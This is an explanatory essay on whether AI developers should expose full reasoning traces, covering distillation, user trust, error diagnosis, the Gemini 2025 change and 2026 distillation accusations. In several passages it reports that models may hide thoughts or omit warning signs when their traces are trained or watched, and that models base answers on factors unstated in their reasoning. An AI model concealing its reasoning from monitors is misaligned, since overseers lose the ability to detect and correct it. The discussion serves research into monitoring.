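# Showing the full reasoning of AI models: what it offers for training small models, user trust and error diagnosis

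## What a reasoning trace is and who can see one

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Companies that sell these models also call it "thinking", "thoughts" or "reasoning tokens". OpenAI introduced this type of model to a wide public with o1 in September 2024, and developers have since differed on how much of the trace they let outsiders read. Some share the full trace, exactly as the model generated it. Others instead show a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a second model usually writes. With several current models, customers see even the summary only if they ask for it.

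The case for showing full traces rests on three benefits described in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025): smaller models can learn from the traces of larger ones, users can draw on the traces when deciding whether to trust an answer, and developers can find where the reasoning went wrong. Each benefit requires something different of the trace. A trace can be good training material even if it convinces no one, and a convincing trace can have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

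### How a model produces a trace

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and one token is drawn from that distribution. A reasoning model does this for the trace and then simply carries on for the answer. If x is the question, z the trace and y the answer, the probability of the whole output is

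p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

so the model computes the answer from the question together with the trace it has just written.

Traces "really are just text", according to *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026). Training teaches the model to write in a scratchpad before it answers, and special marker tokens separate the scratchpad from the answer. Ronacher's example is gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, meaning that anyone can download and run them. In gpt-oss, one marker opens an "analysis" channel, another opens a "final" channel, and a parser sends the contents of each to a different place. To hide the trace, a developer only has to withhold the contents of the analysis channel.

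Models learn to keep the trace separate from the answer, and they sometimes fail to do so. Ronacher describes older models that, with thinking switched off, reasoned inside a tool meant for running shell commands and sent the output to a destination that discards it. Chen and colleagues note that in March 2025, users of DeepSeek's API could deliberately cap the answer at a single token, paying for little more than the trace, and then pass the trace to a cheaper model to finish the job.

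### Who pays for the hidden text

According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The company advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and it bills reasoning tokens as output. An answer in the developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, so the customer is billed for about 3,300 output tokens. At the $50 per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that comes to 16.5 cents, including 15 cents for text the customer never sees. If the token limit runs out while the model is still reasoning, the customer still pays but may get no visible answer.

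The other large developers charge on the same principle. Google charges for the full thoughts but sends customers only a summary. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, explains that turning off the display of thinking makes the answer start sooner but saves no money. Anthropic now bills all thinking tokens as output, whether or not the customer receives any of the text. This does not match what Chen and colleagues wrote in March 2025, that Anthropic charged only for tokens in the final answer when customers used Claude 3.7.

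### One wrong price under three displays

Suppose a shop cuts a price of 80 by 25% and then adds 10% tax. The discounted price is 80 × 0.75 = 60, and with tax it is 60 × 1.10 = 66. A model asked for the final price outputs 60.50 because its trace contains the line "25% of 80 is 25", when the correct figure is 20. How much of this the user can see depends on the display.

| Display | Text on the user's screen |
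|---|---|
| Answer only | The final price is 60.50. |
| Reasoning summary | Applied the discount, then the tax. The final price is 60.50. |
| Full trace | The price is 80 with 25% off. 25% of 80 is 25. 80 − 25 = 55. Tax is 10% of 55, which is 5.50. 55 + 5.50 = 60.50. The final price is 60.50. |

A user who sees only the answer has to redo the calculation to catch the mistake. The summary correctly describes the procedure, with the discount applied before tax, but leaves out the number that is wrong. Only the full trace shows the line with the error, and the user still has to notice it, which is easy in six short sentences but much harder in twenty thousand tokens.

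Real summaries range from near-transcripts of the trace to remarks about tone. In a sample from Anthropic's guide, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary reproduces every division. A summary that close to the trace would have kept the error "25% of 80 is 25". OpenAI's sample, for a question about the capital of France, is mostly about keeping the answer brief and perhaps hinting at the charm of Paris.

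### Terms used for the three benefits

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek distilled its R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into a student with about 7 billion. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce example texts by raising the probability it assigns to each successive token. In answer-only training, the examples contain only the teacher's final answers. In full-trace training, they also contain the teacher's steps, and the student learns to reproduce these even when they are wrong. A student fine-tuned on the example above would therefore be trained to write that 25% of 80 is 25.

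Calibrated trust rises and falls with the correctness of the answers. A user who has it accepts the correct answer, 66, and rejects the wrong one, 60.50. One failure of calibration is false trust, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define as the share of a user's accepted answers that are wrong. A user who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false-trust rate of 40%. Palod and colleagues point out that this rate should be read alongside other measures, because a user can keep it low by rejecting almost everything, including correct answers.

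Error localisation means finding the first wrong step in a trace. In the price example, that step is the claim about 25% of 80. The subtraction after it also gives a wrong figure, 55, but only because it uses the result of that step.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. The formula above allows the answer to depend on the trace but does not guarantee a strong dependence. The model might have reached 60.50 through internal steps that do not appear in the trace, and might have given the same answer even if that line had been corrected. A developer would then have found a real error in the trace but learned nothing about why the answer was wrong.

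### How disclosure changed in 2024 and 2025

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, it withheld the raw traces, partly to keep them from rivals. People using ChatGPT saw a summary written by a model. Customers of the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, got no reasoning text. Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that these customers would pay for tokens missing from the response.

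By contrast, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed R1's trace in its chat window, returned it through the API and published the model's parameters. That March, Chen and colleagues entered the same mathematical puzzle on DeepSeek's and OpenAI's chat sites. DeepSeek's site showed a thorough and apparently raw trace, with frequent uses of "Wait" and "But" where the model backtracked. OpenAI's site hid the reasoning by default and gave a rather short version on request.

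OpenAI's reasoning models had at first shown only a high-level overview of their reasoning, which left developers struggling to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In early February 2025, in the wake of R1's release, the company began to show a more detailed account for o3-mini (Jackson, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, 2025). This account was still an edited version of the model's chains of thought. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in a post, reproduced in Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025), "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer."

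Anthropic went further later that month with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its documentation for the model, *Extended thinking*, presented the visible steps as a form of transparency. In April xAI released Grok 3 Mini, and Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Beta model card* lists its raw traces as accessible. For a few months, developers seemed to be moving toward full display.

In May 2025, Google replaced the raw Gemini thoughts that developers had been able to read with summaries. People who had been using the raw thoughts for debugging complained loudly. Anthropic made a similar change with Claude 4 the same month. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

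### What developers show at the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI now withhold the full reasoning traces of their leading models. Their arrangements are broadly similar: customers can get a summary, and the full reasoning is passed between calls in encrypted form, so the model can continue from it but the customer cannot read it.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI returns a summary of the model's reasoning only if the customer asks for one, and some customers must first verify their organisation. The API also discards the encrypted reasoning when a customer changes model family, moves to a less capable model or switches organisation partway through a conversation. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

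Anthropic also says, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." On Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models, the thinking field is empty unless the developer opts in, in which case it contains a summary written by a different model. Asking Claude to put its internal reasoning in the answer instead may lead to a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

Google lets developers switch on "thought summaries", and Google Cloud's *Pensando*, the Portuguese edition of its guide, describes the same option for the Gemini 4 models. The panel in Google's Agent Studio shows summaries, although the guide's opening promises a view of the whole thought process. xAI, whose documentation now carries the name SpaceXSI, is no longer as open as it was with Grok 3 Mini. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* offers summaries for Grok 4.7 and returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted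 form.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss are the exception, because whoever runs one receives the trace and the answer directly, with no vendor in between to remove anything. Many hosting services also pass the trace on. OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models through one interface, includes it in the response by default. Its *Reasoning Tokens* lists OpenAI's o-series among the models that withhold the trace.

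Even when a model's trace is open, end users may not see it, because the model's operator decides what to display. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI gives those who run the model access to the raw text for analysis and safety research, but tells them to show their own users a summary. Hidden traces are not perfectly secure either. Ronacher wrote in August 2026 about a recent paper that demonstrated how to extract them from closed models.

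The split also limits what outside researchers can test. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1 for their experiment on trust because its actual traces were available, and they had GPT-4o-mini write the summaries. Those summaries imitate the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google display. People outside those companies can't easily check how well such results carry over to the traces of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

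## The case for showing users the full trace

In March 2025, Chen and colleagues in the computer science department at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued for disclosing reasoning traces. They proposed giving academic researchers the full traces and the general public a tidied version. Their reasons apply beyond this proposal, and other advocates of open traces give much the same ones. Chen and colleagues argued informally and left some steps of each argument unstated.

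### Training small models

With the unstated steps filled in, the argument about training has four premises.

1. Many uses call for a model small enough to run on a phone or a laptop, and the strongest reasoning models are far too large for that.
2. A small model improves more by imitating a large model's traces than through reinforcement learning of its own.
3. The improvement comes from the traces, and the large model's final answers alone would not produce it.
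4. Outsiders can train on traces only if they can see them.

If all four hold, a developer who shows full traces helps other people build capable small models. Chen and colleagues hope this will bring AI into personalised education and real-time decision support, and make users less dependent on closed systems such as OpenAI's.

The second premise rests on how reinforcement learning works. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the version that DeepSeek used, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each question and a program gives each attempt a reward r. Training then scores attempt i against the rest of its group:

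A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring any separate reward for correct formatting, then 4 right answers in 16 attempts give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model has nothing to learn from. This will often happen when a weak model attempts hard problems. A trace from a stronger model gives it a complete worked solution to imitate, even for a problem it would never have solved by itself.

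Developers' own comparisons support this premise, though the size of the advantage varies. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across a set of benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning. Mistral found a much smaller gap in a similar comparison, 60.71 against 58.91. Mistral's model has 24 billion parameters, which is large for a phone, but *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) also found distillation ahead in models with fewer than a billion. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation: reinforcement learning keeps a model within the limits of what it could already do, while distillation brings in new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

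A small number of traces may be enough for training. Chen and colleagues cite s1-32B, which was made by fine-tuning an existing model on traces for only 1,000 questions. With an added method for controlling how long it reasons, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. If that result is typical, showing full traces for even a short time could pass a good deal of capability on to other models.

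These results all compare imitation with reinforcement learning or with earlier models. None compares a student that learned from traces with one that learned from the same teacher's answers, so they do not test the third premise.

DeepSeek acted on this argument before Chen and colleagues wrote it down. Its announcement of R1's release on 20 January 2025 included the line "Distill & commercialize freely!" (DeepSeek, 2025), and the company changed its licence to let customers train other models on its API output. It also distilled and published six smaller models, with the stated aim of giving more people access to powerful AI while using less energy.

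On 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation on wider grounds in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that the open-source ecosystem depends on models being able to learn from other models, and that all AI models derive from human knowledge anyway. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and warned that the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted such learning. Meta has a stake in the matter, since it was releasing open-weight models of its own, as *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same day.

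Zuckerberg did not mention reasoning traces. His principle would allow anyone to train on a trace that a developer displays, but it gives developers no reason to display one. Another passage in the essay suggests a reason to hide traces. He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months and that a lead of just two months is "incredibly valuable".

### Judging when to trust an answer

The argument about trust starts from the person who has to act on an answer.

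1. People use AI answers in decisions that matter, and often cannot check the answer directly.
2. The full trace shows the steps that support the answer.
3. Readers can tell sound steps from unsound ones.
4. Readers who find an unsound step trust the answer less, and those who find only sound steps trust it more.

People who see the full trace should then have better calibrated trust. Chen and colleagues give the example of a medical system that shows how it linked a patient's symptoms to a condition. A doctor reading the steps might notice that the system had relied on a symptom the patient doesn't have. Chen and colleagues write mostly about transparency "fostering" trust, but more trust helps only when the answer is right, so the argument is stronger as a claim about calibration.

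A trace doesn't always have to show how the model actually reached its answer. In the shop example, correct multiplications in the trace give the reader good reason to accept 66, because the reader can check them, even if the model reached 66 some other way. To expose bias, however, a trace has to be faithful as well as readable. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a hiring tool favours certain groups, its trace could reveal this and developers could then correct it. But the trace might list only respectable criteria while something else decided the outcome.

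When Anthropic made the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible on 24 February 2025, the first reason it gave was trust. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) says that watching the model think makes its answers easier to understand and check, and might help users get better ones. A second reason was that the thinking is interesting to watch. Some Anthropic researchers with a background in mathematics or physics found Claude's way of exploring a problem and double-checking the result eerily like their own.

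Anthropic's remaining reason concerned alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In earlier research, its staff had looked for signs of possible deception in contradictions between a model's thinking and what it told the user. Chen and colleagues do not make this argument. It is a good reason to read the traces, but Anthropic's staff can do that without making them public. It supports showing them to the public only if outside readers would catch contradictions the company misses.

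The same announcement listed many caveats. Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to the thinking, so users might find it colder than Claude's answers, and the thinking would include some wrong or half-baked ideas. People trying to get around the model's safeguards might learn from it. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be shown might start to hide some of them.

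The most serious caveat to the trust argument concerned faithfulness. Anthropic, the developer that argued most openly for showing the trace, also warned people not to take it as a full account of the model's reasons. Its results up to then suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention in their thinking, and it concluded that monitoring this text could not support strong claims about safety. It published a further test, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in April 2025.

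The display was not quite complete either, because Anthropic encrypted passages of thinking that might be harmful, such as those about cyber attacks or dangerous weapons, and showed a notice in their place. It called the visible thinking a "research preview" and promised to reconsider whether to show it in later models. A footnote suggested a compromise in which a model would keep its thoughts private by default but always answer truthfully when asked about them. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude 4, which showed summaries of its thinking. In its current guide, *Building with extended thinking*, Anthropic promises only "varying levels of transparency" into the model's thought process.

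### Finding out what went wrong

Developers have a more practical use for traces, and the argument for it is the simplest to state.

1. Many wrong answers go back to a particular mistake, such as a misread instruction or a false assumption.
2. The mistake is visible in the full trace, while the answer or a summary may leave it out.
3. Someone who reads the trace can find it.
4. Correcting the mistake, or whatever in the prompt led to it, corrects the answer.

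Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that causes a collision. If engineers could trace the car's reasoning, they might find and repair the fault, and the company would remain accountable for doing so. Accounts of real use came two months later, from people who had been reading raw traces every day until Google removed them.

### The Gemini episode of May 2025

AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's Gemini models. Until May 2025 it showed the raw thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google's API had stopped returning them some months earlier. At its I/O conference that month, Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries and added summaries to the API.

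A complaint titled *Massive Regression* soon appeared on Google's developer forum. It received 107 likes, and dozens of people added their own accounts. A Google employee confirmed that the change was deliberate and asked what people had used raw thoughts for, and users gave fairly specific answers.

Many users had used the traces to catch misunderstandings. One user in *Massive Regression* said they had realised from the trace, more times than they could count, that the model had subtly misread the requirements. Sometimes the model had failed to process a document, but its answer was written as if it had found it. Another user reported that traces very often contained wrong assumptions, including ones caused by context the user had forgotten to supply, and that these were often not evident in the final answer.

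Others had used raw thoughts to check that the model was following their custom instructions, or to adjust agents (systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision). One experienced user read them to decide which parts of a long conversation to delete, because old failed attempts can distract the model. Several valued the frankness of the traces. In a trace, the model might write that the user was clearly wrong and then plan a polite reply, which would not mention the error. There was also a complaint that, without the text, customers could no longer check the number of thinking tokens on their bill.

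These accounts are the best support for the diagnosis argument, partly because the task they describe is modest. Users can notice that a model has misread a request just by comparing the trace with what they meant, even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves. They can also easily test the diagnosis by rewording the prompt and running it again.

The people posting said the summaries did not serve the same purpose. They complained of vague lines about the model having started work on the request, sometimes repeated word for word. Google's staff partly agreed, acknowledging in one reply in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed, especially "for debugging prompts and validating Gemini’s assumptions". In a later post, also in *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API promised earlier notice of future changes and asked for help in improving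 the summaries. The manager explained that product teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons, but did not list them. Users read the post as a refusal, and many asked why Google could not simply offer a switch between summaries and raw thoughts.

Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identifies as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest answer. He wrote in *Massive Regression* that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and that bringing them back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He defended summaries in the consumer Gemini app, where he said very few people read the thoughts. He could imagine raw thoughts eventually becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems, as models did more of their work while reasoning and people needed to follow it.

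None of these replies mentioned distillation. A user had suggested early in the thread that Google's real motive was to stop competitors from training on Gemini's traces, and VentureBeat likewise described hidden traces as a competitive moat.

Google has not restored raw thoughts to the API. *Gemini thinking*, a later Google guide that covers models up to Gemini 3.5, tells developers to study the summaries carefully when they get an unexpected answer. There is no sign that raw thoughts have returned to AI Studio either.

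The thread is limited as evidence. Most people posted because they were angry, and developers who never read the traces had no reason to join in. Nobody counted how often a trace led to the right correction or sent someone after the wrong problem. Some users believed that the summaries had made Gemini's answers worse, but Kilpatrick explained that the system writes the summary afterwards and that the model still reasons with its full thoughts. He accepted that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have become worse at certain tasks, which may be what they had noticed. The thread is good evidence of what some skilled users did with raw traces, but it doesn't show how much better their results were or whether ordinary users would benefit.

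### Disclosure to those who need it most

That gap between skilled and ordinary users is one reason some advocates of openness don't call for showing full traces to everyone. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, written for the newsletter Asimov's Addendum while Anthropic was still showing full traces, proposed graduated disclosure instead. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to check their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems would get decision processes they could audit.

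The main argument for showing users the full trace is that outsiders could learn more about the model. Unless a model is open-weight, only its developer can examine the network's internal activity. Everyone else sees only the outputs and perhaps a summary whose accuracy they can't check. Researchers need full traces to learn whether reasoning predicts bad behaviour, whether summaries match the traces, and whether traces match what the model actually does.

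Anthropic's main caveat, that traces may not be faithful, is also an argument for access, since outsiders cannot establish how faithful traces are without seeing them. This argument would hold even if most readers got nothing from a trace, so it supports access for researchers and auditors, perhaps under contract, much more than showing traces to every user.

### What experiments can settle

For training, the premise that most needs testing is that traces add something the teacher model's answers lack. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a small model on full traces and another on only the answers to the same questions, then comparing their scores.

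The trust argument is weakest in assuming that readers can tell sound steps from unsound ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the false-trust study by Palod and colleagues, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces, and that R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. An experiment can test this by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without the trace, and counting how many of each they accept.

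Diagnosing an error from a trace requires that people or other models can find the mistake, and that the mistake caused the wrong answer. Researchers can test whether people or models find the mistake by using traces whose first wrong step is already known. They can test whether it caused the wrong answer by correcting that step, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether the answer changes.

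## The case for summaries, restricted access or hiding the trace

Developers who withhold full traces rarely deny that some people could use them. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that hiding traces has disadvantages, and Google's Kilpatrick agreed in 2025 that developers had good uses for raw thoughts. But they argue that showing everything to everyone has too many drawbacks. These range from a cluttered chat window to the loss of a safety tool, and the most contentious is that competitors can train their own models on the text.

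### Hiding traces so that developers can monitor them

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI published the day it released o1-preview, briefly gives three reasons for hiding the trace: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring models through their traces. It explains only the monitoring in any detail.

OpenAI hoped to read traces for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes freely. If a developer trains the trace to follow company policy or please readers, the model may just learn to leave out the warning signs while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore ruled out training policy compliance or user preferences into the trace. But a trace without that training may well contain unacceptable content, which OpenAI did not want users to see.

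This doesn't quite justify hiding the trace, because a developer could leave the trace untrained and still show it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The argument probably also assumes that showing traces would tempt developers to train them. A company that shows raw traces to millions of people will get complaints about some of them, and the easiest remedy is to train the model until the complaints stop. The harm would depend on how much such training changes a trace, which experiments can measure.

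OpenAI also said the argument holds only if the trace is faithful and legible. Advocates of full display rely on the same condition when they say a trace could expose a biased hiring tool. If the trace leaves out whatever decided the answer, both users and OpenAI's monitors will miss it.

The trace of o1-preview wasn't entirely free of company policy either. In the same announcement, OpenAI credited part of the model's improved safety to teaching it the company's safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) and other difficult cases, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for the older GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. Teaching a model to consult rules is different from penalising it for writing down a thought that breaks them, and only the penalty conflicts with the monitoring argument. But a developer has to decide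 where one ends and the other begins, and outsiders can't check that decision without seeing the traces.

OpenAI did not say what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison took it to mean that the company didn't want other models to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. He was unhappy with the decision because he builds software on these models and wants to interpret what they do. Chen and colleagues, who also describe benefits of full display, add that traces could reveal a developer's training strategies and datasets. Attackers might also study them for weaknesses, or reuse their persuasive logic in fraud and misinformation.

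Cost is a weaker objection to showing full traces. The developer has to generate the trace, and charges for it, whether or not anyone sees it. Summarizing it adds work. Showing traces becomes expensive mainly if the developer must check and tidy them first.

To partly make up for hiding the trace from users, OpenAI taught o1 to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer. The announcement also included o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems.

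### Summaries for people who won't read the trace

Google's argument for summaries is about convenience. Kilpatrick claimed that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, though he gave no figure. He wrote in *Massive Regression* that Google was building the app as a universal assistant and that he considered summaries a real improvement there, especially as models did more in a single pass.

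Even if the number is tiny, that is only a reason to show a summary by default. People who never open the trace lose nothing if others can open it. Kilpatrick himself treated developers as a separate case. He said that when Google removed raw thoughts from the API, it left them in AI Studio for developers.

OpenAI's advice about gpt-oss makes a better case for summaries, because it can't be meant to keep the traces from competitors. Anyone can download the model and read them. OpenAI tells operators not to show raw traces to their users because a trace might contain harmful content or reveal things the operator meant to keep private, such as the instructions given to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful material.

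Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to offer unhappy customers a 10% refund, and to go up to 30% only if they threaten to leave. The assistant offers a customer 10%, but its trace might well mention the 30%, because the model has to take its instructions into account. A summary could leave out the 30%, which would protect the shop, but the customer would be better off seeing the full trace. Blocking dangerous material is easier to defend as a service to the public, though a filter could also do this without hiding the rest of the trace.

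Another reason for summaries is that raw traces might mislead their readers. Chen and colleagues worry that a detailed trace could falsely reassure medical staff who lack the knowledge to spot a subtle error. They also mention models that plan at length without acting, settle a question by reasoning alone when they could have tested it, or switch between languages within a trace. Someone who reads only one of the languages may be unable to follow the argument.

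A summary can fix the trace's language and length, but it is less clear that it fixes false confidence. In the shop-price example, the summary left out the only wrong line. A reader misled by the full trace would probably have accepted the summary too.

### Different access for different users

Chen and colleagues try to keep the benefits and limit the damage by sorting users into three groups.

| Users | What they would see | Main conditions |
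|---|---|---|
| Academic and other non-commercial researchers | Full traces, plus data such as the model's confidence scores | Ethics review for sensitive topics, removal of personal data, no redistribution or commercial use |
| Businesses | Restricted access under a paid licence | Fees that rise with risk, volume and company size; outside audits; no reverse-engineering or use against competitors |
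| General public | A concise, step-by-step account in plain language, with more detail on request | A prominent warning about errors; no reliance on it for medical, financial or legal decisions without an expert |

Developers would build the filters and verify users' identities, universities would police their researchers, and regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission would penalise violations. A start-up making a diagnostic tool, for example, would have to pass an independent ethics audit, pay a fee adjusted for risk and attach a warning to its output.

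The proposal is partly sensible, because researchers who want to know whether traces are faithful need the unedited text and most people asking for a recipe don't. But it would deliver less of the promised benefits than it first appears to. Academics could use traces to develop small models but could not commercialise the traces, and businesses could not use them to undermine other companies in the industry. That would leave little room for the independent, widely available small models that Chen and colleagues hope for. A ban on redistribution would also stop researchers from publishing the traces behind their findings, so others would need their own access to check the work.

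The public would get a reasoning summary with numbered steps instead of the trace itself. Developers would have to cut repeated loops, turn equations into plain language and flag biased logic for revision, and this editing could hide a mistake. Users could ask for more detail, but Chen and colleagues do not say that this would include the full text.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Competitors would most like to join the academic group because it gets the most access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the company's arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and that the company responded with stricter verification. A tiered scheme would favour nearly the same users, and stricter checks would also burden honest applicants.

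The penalties may not stop a determined company either. Chen and colleagues propose fines of up to 200% of the licence fee, so a business paying $50,000 would risk losing at most $100,000 and its access. Request limits help against bulk copying, but fine-tuning s1-32B required traces for only 1,000 questions. Watermarks can identify the source of a leak once the text appears in public, but a company can train on the text without publishing it. A contract with one developer also doesn't restrict the use of traces from an open-weight model that anybody can run.

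These problems don't rule out a small programme for vetted researchers under contract. Extending it to every university and business would be much harder.

### Traces as useful text

Kambhampati and colleagues dispute that the trace is a record of the model's reasoning. They hold that traces are intermediate text that can help a model reach a correct answer, but that people should not read them as explanations. Most of the positions so far are based on the premise that the trace does record the model's reasoning, and differ on who should read it.

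The way these models are trained gives good grounds for this. In the reinforcement learning described earlier for R1, the reward depends mainly on the final answer. Suppose a model attempts the shop-price problem twice and reaches 66 both times. In the first attempt all the arithmetic is correct, but in the second the model writes that 25% of 80 is 25. Both attempts receive the same reward for the answer. Training therefore favours any text that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not the text is true or a person can follow it. Since the model also learned to write from human text, the result can still sound like someone thinking aloud.

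If the sceptics are right, full traces are still useful for training small models, because a small model could learn from traces that explain nothing. But their benefits for user trust and error diagnosis are in doubt.

The sceptics' view rules out treating a published trace as an explanation that a company owes its users, but it doesn't settle who should have access. A sceptic could support publishing traces for research and training while objecting to a chat window that labels them "thoughts".

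The sceptical view has limits. A trace can affect the result even when it explains that result poorly. Readers can also check a multiplication wherever it came from, and the Gemini developers who found misread instructions needed only a clue they could test. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument is stronger when people take a trace on trust than when they use it to look for something they can verify.

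### Why the training benefit is also the main objection

Training a model to write good traces is expensive, and anyone who can copy the traces can avoid part of that expense. If a small model learns more from them than from its own trial and error, as the case for full display assumes, then so does a competitor's model. Displaying the traces makes them available both to hobbyists building models for phones and to companies building rival products.

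OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) explains that traces can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them especially valuable for training. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask another company's model and how often.

The dispute over distillation is about doing it without permission, and hardly anyone objects to the technique itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and according to CNAS, some, including OpenAI, sell tools that let customers do something similar. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April and described the US companies' complaint as a breach of their terms of service. That contractual charge is narrower than the theft American officials often allege.

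Copying also creates a security risk if the student learns a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, but not its refusals. OpenAI gives the example of a model that helps defenders find flaws in software. A student trained on many of its harmless answers might pick up skills that attackers can also use, and the student's owner might not add comparable protections. Anthropic warns that foreign governments could put copied models to military or surveillance use, and that the danger grows if the makers of these models release them openly.

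It is plausible that a model trained on another model's outputs would lack its safeguards, because many safeguards are not in the model's text. Filters that screen requests and staff who close suspicious accounts don't pass to a student through training examples. A habit of refusing could pass on if the examples included refusals, but someone collecting solutions to coding problems has little reason to include any. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading American labs set up together, writes in *Adversarial Distillation* that copiers can replicate capabilities "without necessarily" replicating the safety measures. Anthropic went further in February and called such models unlikely to retain the safeguards, but its announcement included no safety test of a copied model. A company that distils another's model can also add its own safeguards.

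### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had high confidence about which company was behind each campaign. At about the same time, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*.

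The White House took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes presidential adviser Michael Kratsios, who warned that such copying let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

In a joint advisory issued on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out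 the cost of the data obtained this way.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time it accused seven Chinese labs. Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is over nine times the total for all three companies in the February announcement. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for several other labs.

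| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not among the accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not among the accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

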